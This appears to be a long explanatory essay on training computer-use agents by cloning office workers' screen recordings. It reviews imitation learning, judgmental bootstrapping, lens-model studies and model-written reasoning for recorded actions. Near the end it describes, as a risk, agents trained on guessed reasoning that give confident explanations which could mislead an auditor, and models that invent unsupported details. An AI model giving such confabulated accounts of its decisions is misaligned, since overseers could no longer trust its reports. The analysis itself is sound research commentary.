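*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) measured how long the effect can last. In its experiment, one of five options was correct in each episode. The expert usually chose it, and the clone received noisy feedback after every choice. In some settings the clone picked an option at random and kept repeating it, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback that mostly favored switching, so it was right only one time in five. Small changes in the amount of noise could make a working clone fail.

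More recordings don't solve this, because the expert never made the clone's mistakes, so the recordings can't show what she would have done after them. Ortega and colleagues note that neither a more capable model nor more data removes the bias. Their solution is to let the model act during training while the expert says what she would do, much as DAgger does to limit the buildup of errors. Swamy and colleagues found that such methods, and ones that let the learner practice in the real environment, matched the expert whenever the feedback contained enough information. For this to work, early mistakes must be reversible, as they are in a simulation, but a company may find it hard to recover money it has already paid out.

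How much this matters depends on how quickly the agent can learn the hidden fact from its surroundings. If the manager on duty signs the first e-mail of the day, that signature is better evidence than the agent's own last click. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations are this informative.

### What recordings show that finished documents lack

The limits so far concern information missing from the recording, but a recording can still reveal a good deal about a decision that the finished document leaves out. Before the clerk approved a $260 hotel bill, she may have looked up the dates of a trade fair, opened two colleagues' bills from the same week, typed half a refusal, and deleted it. The lookups show what she thought might matter, and their order suggests what she doubted first. The deleted refusal shows that the decision was close, which can't be seen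 in the finished file.

Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, likewise suggest that traces of people's work may expose procedures nobody has put into words. They cite a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, in which an AI assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by 15 percent on average and helped novices most. This is evidence that records can pass on tacit skill, but customer support suits recording unusually well because a conversation contains most of what the worker was responding to. There seems to be no comparable measurement of how much an office agent would learn from pauses or deleted drafts.

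Later screens can also explain earlier actions. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) observes that when someone taps "System" in a phone's settings, the reason often becomes visible only when the submenu opens. In the claims office, an e-mail the next morning might tell the traveler that the manager had agreed. A model trained on the whole sequence could then learn that the manager's answer settled the matter. But an agent with a new bill has to decide before such an e-mail exists, so it would know that it needs the manager's answer but would still have to get it.

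Pauses can help a person who studies the recordings, but they are a risky input for a clone. Suppose the manager wants a long explanation over the phone before he approves a bill, but refuses one in a few seconds. The length of the silence before each click then predicts the clerk's decision perfectly, and a clone could match every decision in the held-out recordings. But a clone that makes no phone calls would pause only briefly before its own clicks, so it would refuse every bill.

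Even a complete record may not show how the expert got from the evidence to the decision. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model to copy a program that asks a user to compare pairs of films, estimates the user's tastes from the answers, and recommends a new film. The copy found the user's best film 8.5 percent of the time when its training data contained only the questions, answers and recommendations, and 34.5 percent of the time when the data also included the program's running estimates. The program itself found the best film 41 percent of the time.

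The copy trained on actions alone asked fairly good questions. When the researchers calculated the best recommendation from the answers it had collected, they recovered much of the program's success. On a different puzzle about testing hidden circuits, the estimates made almost no difference (92.0 against 92.7 percent), because the test results provided most of the solution. This is a weaker limit than an unrecorded phone call, since the record contained everything the copy needed and a better model might have worked it out. But the program could print accurate estimates at every step, which no clerk can do.

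Other recording equipment could fill some of the gaps. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of people's gaze to reduce causal confusion in cloned behavior. An eye tracker could show that the clerk had read the hotel's address and ignored the comment box, though it would be even more intrusive than screen recording.

A company can also change what the demonstrator knows. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid part of the task from the people giving demonstrations, who then had to explore to find out what to do. Clones of these people did better on new tasks than clones of fully informed experts, both in video games and when a robot had to fit pegs into holes. In their analysis, the error on new tasks scales with

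√(I / m)

where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator had, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting that information to a quarter would therefore halve the error, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks.

If the result carries over to offices, the most useful person to record may be a competent newcomer who has to look everything up on the screen. A veteran already knows the answer, and that private knowledge could make her recordings harder to learn from. When Zuckerberg argued for recording Meta's own staff, he assumed that the demonstrators' intelligence was what mattered, and a clever newcomer would meet that criterion too.

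### How people change the recording

Employees know when a company is recording them and can change what it collects. This matters most when the missing work differs from the rest. Suppose the clerk handles 100 over-limit bills, and the manager approves 70. Twenty of the 100 involve a traveler's illness, and the manager approves 19 of those. If the clerk pauses the recording for all 20, the log shows 51 approvals out of 80, or about 64 percent. A clone trained on this log will underestimate how often the manager approves bills and will have no examples of how the office handles bills involving illness. If 20 random bills had been missing instead, the approval rate would have stayed close to 70 percent.

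Meta's staff could do this through 30-minute pauses and exemptions, but the company has not published how many people used them or for what. Given what employees had complained about, it is reasonable to guess that they paused the tool mainly for sensitive work.

The evidence that employees moved their work to other devices is thinner. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes one anonymous source, who said that such tracking makes employees "use other devices for most of the real computer usage". The article doesn't say whether this person worked at Meta or give any figures. It also predicts that workers may start to sabotage AI training.

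There is better evidence that workers withhold knowledge in general. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research that treats this as an established workplace behavior and links it to fear of AI. They also cite a 2026 working paper by Cullen, Li and Li for the claim that workers begin to hold back when they expect an employer to use their contributions against them. It is less clear whether screen recording has this effect. A claims clerk can't easily withhold her clicks, because she has to process the claims, but she can more easily stop doing optional things that help explain her decisions, such as adding a comment or confirming a phone call in writing.

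If the manager also kept his answers off the recorded screen, the notes in the earlier example would disappear, and the clone's agreement with the clerk would fall from 85 percent back to 70. The company would have trouble noticing, because its log would look like the log of any office where people settle things by phone.

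## How much of an expert's judgment shows in the decisions alone?

Even a log that nobody has tampered with contains only part of what an expert knows. Psychologists began measuring how large that part is decades before companies recorded screens. They gave experts a few facts about each case, collected their judgments, and fitted a simple formula that predicted the judgments from the facts. If they also knew how the cases had turned out, they could check whether the formula or the expert was more accurate. Replacing a person with a formula fitted to their decisions became known as judgmental bootstrapping. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits Henry Wallace, later US vice president, with proposing such formulas in 1923 as a way to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind".

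### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

The best-known test used judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each of them rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but the psychologists saw only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings:

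predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores, and the b's are the numbers that best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, so each formula was a very simple imitation of one psychologist.

Goldberg then measured how well the psychologists' and the formulas' judgments correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. For 86 percent of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

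The improvement is small, and both scores are low compared with the 0.46 reached by a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves. But it is surprising that a copy beat the original without using any correct answers, especially since clinicians believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the test scores, which a weighted sum can't represent.

Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same scores differently from day to day, while the formula always gives them the same rating. The formula keeps the steady part of her judgment without the fluctuations, much as the cloned autopilots flew more smoothly than their pilots. Another of his results supports this explanation, since the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to that average scored 0.33. Averaging had already canceled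 most of the random variation, so the formula had little left to remove.

Dawes found a similar effect in 1971 in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. However, the committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed over the years, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

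By 1979 Dawes knew of only one published case in which experts predicted better than formulas fitted to their own judgments. Bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt with 74 percent accuracy, against 72 percent for the formulas. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, most of the formulas beat the loan officers whose predictions they were fitted to.

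Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013) quotes Dawes as writing that a model can improve on someone who is "following valid principles but following them poorly". Dawes added that the person's lapses must not vary systematically with the facts she is considering. A formula fitted to the claims clerk's decisions will leave out the extra harshness she shows on days when she has a headache. But if she is harsher whenever the traveler is junior, and the claim form shows the traveler's rank, the formula will copy her bias and apply it more consistently than she did.

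### Random weights did about as well

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested whether each formula had captured its expert's way of weighing the facts by replacing the fitted weights with random ones. They kept the direction of each effect, so that higher grades still counted in an applicant's favor, but drew the sizes at random 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the resulting correlations with the true answers.

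| What people predicted | Person | Formula fitted to the person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

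On average, random weights did about as well as weights copied from the experts, and equal weights did better than both in every study. The formulas' success therefore owed little to how the experts weighted the facts. It depended much more on using the right facts and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and people had chosen the facts before any fitting began.

Dawes thought experts excel at knowing what to look for but are much worse at combining what they find. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

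A computer-use agent gets screenshots instead of a short list of well-chosen facts, so it has to work out which details matter. It may have learned much of how to do this in pretraining rather than from the clerk's clicks.

The formulas predicted experts' judgments roughly as well as the experts' own consistency allowed, and they often produced better decisions than the experts did. But they are poor evidence of the experts' reasons. Psychologists called them "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a person's judgments without describing the mental process behind them.

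### How much good judgment a formula misses

A formula can beat an expert overall and still lack something valuable that she knows. The lens model equation separates the two effects. It starts from two formulas that use the same facts, one fitted to the expert's judgments and the other to the true outcomes. Then

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ** is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
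- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she weighs the facts much as she should.
- **Rₑ** is how well the outcome formula predicts the outcomes.
- **Rₛ** is how well the expert's formula predicts her judgments, which psychologists usually treat as her consistency.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas.

The term C measures valid judgment that the formula misses. C is positive if, for example, the clerk approves some bills that her formula would refuse, and these bills turn out to be legitimate more often than the outcome formula predicted. If her departures from her formula are only noise, C is zero.

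Her formula is perfectly consistent and has no judgment beyond its weights, so its accuracy is G · Rₑ. In Goldberg's data, the averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Replacing the typical psychologist with a formula raises the first part to 0.31 but removes the second. The psychologists knew something that the formulas missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this knowledge added.

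*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of formulas fitted to their judgments averaged 0.64. C averaged only 0.05, but that figure is partly an assumption, because Karelaia and Hogarth used zero for the many laboratory papers that gave no value.

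In tasks with experts, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. The formulas' advantage was only 0.01 over experts, compared with 0.11 over novices. Putting the experts' averages into the equation suggests that judgment outside the formula supplied about 0.06 of their accuracy of 0.49. That share is modest, but it canceled most of what the formulas gained from consistency.

C doesn't show where the extra judgment comes from. The clerk may combine facts on the screen in a way that a weighted sum can't, for example by worrying about a round total only when she doesn't know the hotel. A neural network could learn this from enough recordings. But she may also use facts that nobody recorded, which the network would miss just as the formula does. Karelaia and Hogarth suspected that people used unrecorded facts in tasks where they had to find the relevant information themselves. C averaged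 0.13 in those tasks, and 0.03 when the researchers supplied the information.

These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems. The experts' tasks were also less predictable than the novices', so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

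### Broken legs

A formula that does well on average can still fail badly in a rare case. Meehl, who generally favored formulas, gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have been included in it.

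Defenders of formulas reply that people see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 hotel bills and gets 15 wrong. If the clerk reverses 20 of its decisions, including those 15, errors fall to 5. If she reverses 60, including the same 15, errors rise to 45. Her reversals reduce errors only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

Dawes argued that people overrate their ability to spot exceptions because they remember the times when they were right. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's earlier formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better. Dawes also searched the literature and found no study in which clinicians beat a statistical method when both used the same recorded facts.

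That last condition limits the reply, because a broken leg is a fact that the formula lacks. The clerk's phone calls should also lead to fewer wrong decisions than a clinician's hunches, because even if she calls about too many bills, she doesn't reverse anything until the manager has answered.

### A test for information outside the data

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that can detect whether experts use facts missing from the data, even if an algorithm is more accurate than they are. The paper applies the test to doctors' decisions about whether to hospitalize 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. A doctor can learn more by talking to the patient, such as whether they take blood thinners.

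The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on the nine facts, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors. It is an error to discharge a patient who then has a serious outcome, or to admit one who doesn't. (Serious outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and a return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home.)
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' admission decisions, and count the errors again.
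4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If doctors used only the nine facts and some random variation, swapping the decisions for two patients with the same nine facts would remove errors as often as it added them. A swap makes a difference only when the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a serious outcome. Among 1,000 pairs of matching patients, 44 met both conditions. The doctors had admitted the patient with the serious outcome in 42 of them and the other patient in 2. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

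Yet only 55 percent of the doctors' decisions were correct. They admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent had a serious outcome. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 would have been correct 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. Replacing the doctors with this rule would improve average accuracy but lose the useful information that only the doctors had.

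The test shows that such information exists, but not how useful it is. It also doesn't account for any effect of the decision on the outcome. Admission itself could make a serious outcome more likely to be recorded, because admitted patients are easier to treat urgently and urgent treatment counted as a serious outcome. This problem is probably limited, since a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the researchers counted discharged patients who had to come back.

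A company could run the same test on its expense claims if it had a reliable later verdict, such as an audit, for each claim. If swapping the decisions between claims that look alike on screen nearly always added errors, the clerks must have known something that the recordings lack. Alur and colleagues warn that their method works poorly when the data has many variables. Two screenshots are almost never identical, so the company would first have to reduce each claim to a few fields.

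The same idea can help decide which cases to leave to people. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) looks for groups of cases that are effectively indistinguishable to every model a company might use. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) then uses human judgment only where it improves on all of those models. In the claims office, the clerk would probably handle over-limit bills and the model would handle the rest.

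### Customer support

The most influential evidence that records of skilled work can help other people is a customer-support study cited by Ekelhart and colleagues. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers during the gradual introduction of an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. About 1,300 workers received the assistant, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

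With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The study's original abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), reports only "suggestive evidence" that the assistant spread the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers. Ekelhart and colleagues treat it as established that the assistant, which had learned from successful workers' conversations, spread their tacit conversational patterns to everyone else.

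The pattern of gains fits this account, because novices have the most to learn from the best workers, but it also fits other explanations. The assistant improved workers' English, particularly among international staff, and a general language model could do that without training on skilled workers' chats. Suggested replies also save typing. The researchers compared workers with and without the assistant. To isolate the effect of the best workers' knowledge, they would have needed a second assistant that had not learned from those workers.

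The knowledge may not have been deeply tacit either. An experienced worker who always asks about the software version first could probably explain why if anyone asked. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, gives another reason for caution. AI assistance improved workers' interactions with customers but not the resolution of customers' problems, and it disrupted the workflow of top performers.

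The assistant studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues may have passed on tacit knowledge, but it had two advantages over a model trained on a log of office work. It had a nearly complete record of each case, and it could learn from successful workers because a support company can identify them by whether problems get resolved and how quickly. Plain behavior cloning has no information about which workers are successful. The support workers could also ignore a bad suggestion, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would have done alone.

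### Rare cases and unrecorded ones

Imitation may work for rare tasks too. The abstract on Brynjolfsson's page for *Generative AI at Work* reports that the assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, where workers had less training and experience. A problem that each worker meets once a year comes up about 5,000 times a year among 5,000 workers. If the chats include both the problem and the solution, a model can learn from all of those cases.

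Office tasks that are repetitive and fully visible on the screen are therefore good candidates for imitation, and so are some that seem rare. One clerk may rarely see a hotel bill in an unfamiliar currency, but a large company that pools its clerks' recordings will have many examples. A model trained on them could do better than a typical clerk because it doesn't get tired. It will do better still if an auditor has marked which recorded decisions were wrong.

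Pooling doesn't help with decisions that people settle in conversation, however common they are. For those, the company would have to get the answers in writing or keep a person to decide.

Some cases are rare even across a whole company, such as the first claims after an earthquake closes most of a city's hotels. The screen may show everything relevant, but no clerk has handled such a claim before, so a model would have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

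## Can a model fill in the reasoning that the expert never stated?

Pretraining may also help with ordinary claims, where the recording shows what the clerk decided but not why. Developers often have a language model add reasoning that explains the decision, and the agent then learns to write similar reasoning before it acts.

### How models write the missing thoughts

For OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three roles. As the generator, it wrote a thought leading up to each recorded action, based on the task's goal, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the action itself. A red marker showed where the mouse had clicked, and the model also received an enlarged image of that spot. As the reflector, it looked for annotators' mistakes and checked that the generator's text fit the screenshot and the action. As the summarizer, it rewrote annotators' vague goals as precise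 ones. This cost about 60 cents per task.

The finished text has up to three parts: a description of the screen, a thought that reviews progress and plans ahead, and a one-line statement of the action. For the clerk's $260 hotel bill, the description might list the total and the $200 limit. The thought might be that the stay falls during a trade fair, so the price is reasonable, and the action would be to click "Approve".

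Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write thoughts for the actions in their YouTube tutorials. They asked it to write four to eight sentences in the first person, as if it were the presenter, including what "I" aim to accomplish and why now. They told it to rely mainly on the screens before and after the action, treat the presenter's speech as only "a weak hint for why", and avoid hedging.

Relying on the screens is sensible for working out what the presenter clicked, but the reason for the click seems better judged from the presenter's words, which are the only direct evidence of what they were thinking. The ban on hedging also leaves the model no good way to write that the reason is unclear.

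*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes a similar method called thought completion, in which the model also sees the thoughts it wrote for earlier steps. This keeps the reasoning consistent between steps, but a wrong guess at the start can affect all the later ones. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) applied the technique outside office software, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write reasons for 230,965 actions by Amazon shoppers.

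### Scores with and without added reasoning

The full recipe behind OpenCUA's large gain on OSWorld also changed other things, such as the mix of training data. Wang and colleagues' narrower comparisons give a better idea of what the reasoning contributed:

| What varied | Version | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thought in training | Shorter, from an earlier method | 11.5% |
| | Longer, with checks for mistakes | 15.3% |
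| Format of the training text | Thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of all three formats | 18.5% |
| What the agent writes during the test | Action only | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

The content of the training text mattered more than whether the agent wrote out a thought during the test. An agent trained on all three formats lost only 1.6 percentage points, or about six of the 369 tasks, when it skipped the thought and stated its action immediately. Describing the screen first lowered the score slightly, apparently because the descriptions included irrelevant details that misled the agent.

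Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer thoughts help agents correct their own mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent had to install a browser extension saved on the desktop. It went to Chrome's online store by mistake and reached a sign-in page, where it wrote that it might not need to sign in to install a local file. It then went back, found the developer setting, and loaded the extension. Writing down the doubt may well have helped the agent correct its mistake, though this is a single case that the researchers chose.

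*WebSTAR* (2025) reports less favorable results. It compared agents trained with and without added thoughts on three web-browsing tests, using two sizes of model. When the agents had one try at each task, the added thoughts lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, in one case from 23.0 to 17.0 percent. When they had four tries and needed only one success, the added thoughts raised the score in all six. *WebSTAR* presents this as greater robustness, but the agents may just have varied more from one try to the next. That variation is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt, but a claims office usually has only one chance to pay a bill correctly.

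### Copying reasoning that really guided the action

Earlier researchers trained models to copy reasoning along with actions, but they had the demonstrator's actual reasoning to copy. In procedure cloning, introduced in 2022, the expert is typically a program, such as a search algorithm that solves mazes. The training data includes the intermediate steps of its search, and the model learns to reproduce those steps before choosing a move. Learning the steps improved the model's performance on mazes it had not seen. Much the same principle applied to the film recommender that improved when its training data included the original program's running estimates.

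*Thought Cloning* (2023) does something similar with sentences. One part of the model predicts the demonstrator's next thought, and another uses that thought to predict the action. In simplified form, training adjusts the model to

maximize Σₜ [ log p(thoughtₜ | task, observations, earlier thoughts) + log p(actionₜ | task, observations, thoughtₜ) ]

"Thought Cloning" trains a model with a loss that has two terms. The first rewards the model for thinking as the demonstrator did, and the second is behavior cloning with the thought as an extra input. The method outperformed ordinary behavior cloning. Both the thoughts and the actions in the experiments were synthetic, although the paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking. The demonstrator was a program that solved the tasks, and the researchers translated its internal states into sentences.

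A program's internal states determine what it does next, so a model that learns them has learned the reasons for the program's actions. Developers who add reasoning to their training data train agents in nearly the same way, but that reasoning is a second model's guess. The success of procedure cloning and thought cloning is therefore good evidence that training on true reasons helps, but much weaker evidence that training on guessed reasons does.

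### Would the worker recognize the thought?

Better scores mean that the text helps an agent act, but they don't show that it matches what the worker was thinking. A thought can be a good plan for the next step even if the worker never had it. The generator is also given the action in advance, and usually several thoughts would lead to that action. The clerk might have approved the bill because of the trade fair, because her manager said yes, or because she misread the total.

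*UI-TARS* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, warns that when a model writes the thought behind an action, knowing the action "may bias the thought to conform to the action". The developers therefore hide the action from the model. An early version of the agent writes several thoughts, each followed by its own action, and the developers keep a thought whose action matches the one the person took.

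This should remove explanations that only make sense in hindsight, but it can't distinguish between reasons that lead to the same click. In the example of the ten over-limit bills that look identical on the screen, the clerk approved three after calling her manager. The method would keep an argument for approval in those three cases and an argument for refusal in the other seven, so an agent trained on them would learn to produce both arguments. For a new bill, the agent has to write its thought from the screen alone, so the thought can't contain the manager's answer. The agent would still approve about 30 percent of such bills at random, but each decision would now come with a confident explanation that could mislead an auditor.

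The obvious way to check added reasoning is to compare it with workers' own accounts of what they were thinking, but no study appears to have done this for office work. The closest is *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), which compared what students said while solving problems in a computer tutor with what models predicted they would say next. Its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Predicting a student's next remark is a different task from explaining a known action, but added reasoning would probably have the same faults, particularly when the model is told not to hedge.

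*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) compared people and models that described their thoughts while using the same app. Among those who finished, people took about 10.4 steps on average and models took about 7.5. The models also mentioned fewer problems with the app. When unsure what to do, people were more likely than models to explore several options. If models describe the clerk's work in the same way, they will make a hesitant decision look straightforward and leave out the doubts that made her pick up the phone.

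Online shopping data would allow a more direct comparison. *OPeRA* (2025) recorded real shoppers' actions and some of the reasons they gave for them, though it has only 604 reasons for 28,904 actions. *Customer-R1* (2025), a system that simulates shoppers, used part of this data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing reasons. Researchers could instead hide some of the real reasons, have a model write its own for the same actions, and see how often the two agree.

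Even then, the clerk's disagreement wouldn't prove the model wrong, since people often explain their own decisions badly. Testing what each reason predicts would be more informative. If she approved the bill because of the trade fair, as the model inferred, she should refuse a similar bill from an ordinary week. If she approves that one too, the inferred reason is probably wrong, even if she agrees with it.

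### What a model already knows about office work

There is a good argument that the guesses will often be right anyway. A language model has been trained on accounting manuals, travel policies, audit reports and many complaints about expenses. It has learned from them that hotels raise their prices during trade fairs and that finance departments usually make allowances for this. The recording therefore only has to indicate which of many familiar reasons applies, which takes much less evidence than discovering the clerk's reasons from her clicks alone.

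Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact:

P(reason | recording) ∝ P(reason) · P(recording | reason)

Pretraining supplies the first factor on the right, which is how plausible a reason is before the model sees the recording. The second factor is how likely the recorded actions would be if that were the reason. Suppose the model considers two explanations for the approved bill equally plausible: either the clerk made allowance for a trade fair, or she overlooked the limit. The recording shows her looking up the dates of the fair. She might do that in 60 percent of cases if the fair was her reason, but in only 2 percent if she had overlooked the limit. The probability of the trade fair explanation therefore rises from 50 percent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97 percent. A model that knew nothing about offices might need hundreds of examples, rather than one search, to become that confident.

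This is probably the best case for learning judgment from recordings, and much office work may suit it. There is little direct evidence, though. Wang and colleagues found that mixing general text into the training data made their agent slightly better at using computers. They also found that the agent failed some tasks because it lacked relevant knowledge, such as how to use a spreadsheet's lookup function. Both results suggest that background knowledge matters, but they concern how to operate software, not why an office makes the decisions it does.

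The argument also depends on the model being able to generate the true reason. Suppose the company's founder once told the accounts staff never to question hotel bills from the field engineers, who often work through the night. Nobody wrote this down, and the clerk learned it from a colleague. A model would be unlikely to infer this rule, even if it had been trained on a thousand travel policies.

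Enough recordings could still reveal the exception. Suppose the model initially assigns ordinary policy 1,000 times the probability of a special rule for engineers. Under ordinary policy, the clerk would approve one in ten over-limit bills with no visible excuse. Under the special rule, she would approve every such bill from an engineer. Each time she approves such a bill from an engineer, the odds in favor of the special rule grow tenfold, so three approvals make the two explanations equally likely and five make the special rule 100 times more likely.

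But OpenCUA's generator processes one recording at a time, so it can't compare the five approvals. It would probably write an ordinary explanation for each, perhaps that one bill was only slightly over the limit and that another came from an expensive city. These explanations would sound sensible, but they would replace the odd rule that the company actually follows, and an agent that learned from them might start approving slightly excessive bills for everyone.

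Comparing many recordings before writing any explanations would help with this exception, because the screen shows who the engineers are. It would not help when an exception depends on something off the screen, or when the possible reasons always appear together in the recordings.

### Inferring people's goals from their activity

Several groups have measured how well models infer what people are trying to do on a computer. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of people doing assigned tasks on websites and Android phones. Two AI models and two people who had not seen the assignments described the task behind each recording. A human judge then decided whether each description matched the assignment.

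| Who described the task | Websites | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

These are old models, and current ones would probably do better, but people also misidentified some tasks. On the Android recordings, the two observers' descriptions matched each other 94 percent of the time but matched the real task only 76 percent of the time. One kind of mismatch with the real task arose when the assignment was to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. The recording showed someone opening the Wi-Fi settings and stopping there, so observers inferred that the person had wanted to see the settings. Similarly, if a company has reviewers check the reasoning a model added, and the reviewers see only the recording, they may agree with the model because both have made the same reasonable mistake.

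In *Small Models, Big Results*, a later Google team (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) had a small model summarize each action separately, then trained it to infer the overall goal from the summaries. They scored the results with F1, which is high when a description contains most of the right details and few wrong ones. The small model scored 0.752 on website recordings, compared with 0.730 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did the scoring, and repeated scoring of the same results varied by about 0.016, so the small model's lead is slight. One person compared 20 of the small model's descriptions with those it produced using a simpler method, and preferred the two-step method's in 12 cases and the simpler method's in 4.

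Unlike OpenCUA and VideoAgentTrek, Cohen and colleagues discarded guesses about motives. Their model tended to add its own interpretation of what the person wanted, so they told it to put this in a separate field called "speculative intent", which they deleted. They also found that when the correct answers used in training contained details missing from the summaries, the model learned to invent such details. Removing the unsupported details from the training answers raised the share of details in its descriptions that were correct from 0.756 to 0.814, but also made the model miss slightly more of the true ones.

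Added reasoning could teach an agent the same bad habit. If the clerk approved a bill because of a phone call, any apparent justification in the training text must come from something other than the call. An agent trained on many such examples may learn to always supply a justification, even when the screen doesn't contain one.

Both Google studies also tested something easier than recovering reasons. Their correct answers describe what a person was supposed to do, such as book a certain flight, but not why the person preferred that flight. Cohen and colleagues note that someone might choose a flight for its price or its departure time.

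Systems that watch one person for longer can look for motives as well as tasks. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that turns a person's activity into written statements about them, each with a confidence score, and revises the statements as more evidence arrives. Eighteen people rated 76 percent of the statements drawn from their e-mail as correct, and five people who let the system watch their screens for five days gave the same rating to 79 percent of theirs. Some of the correct statements described more than on-screen actions, such as that one participant was unhappy with their job.

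These figures are encouraging, but many of the statements were easy, such as where a participant worked, and a simpler version that considered each e-mail separately got 74 percent right. The confidence scores were also weak. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The screen-based system scored 0.28, while a system that gave every statement a probability of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Its errors were mostly toward too little confidence, which is the safer direction, but a company could not have used the scores to decide which statements to trust. The researchers call the screen a narrow proxy for a person's context, and participants pointed out that it missed what they did on their phones.

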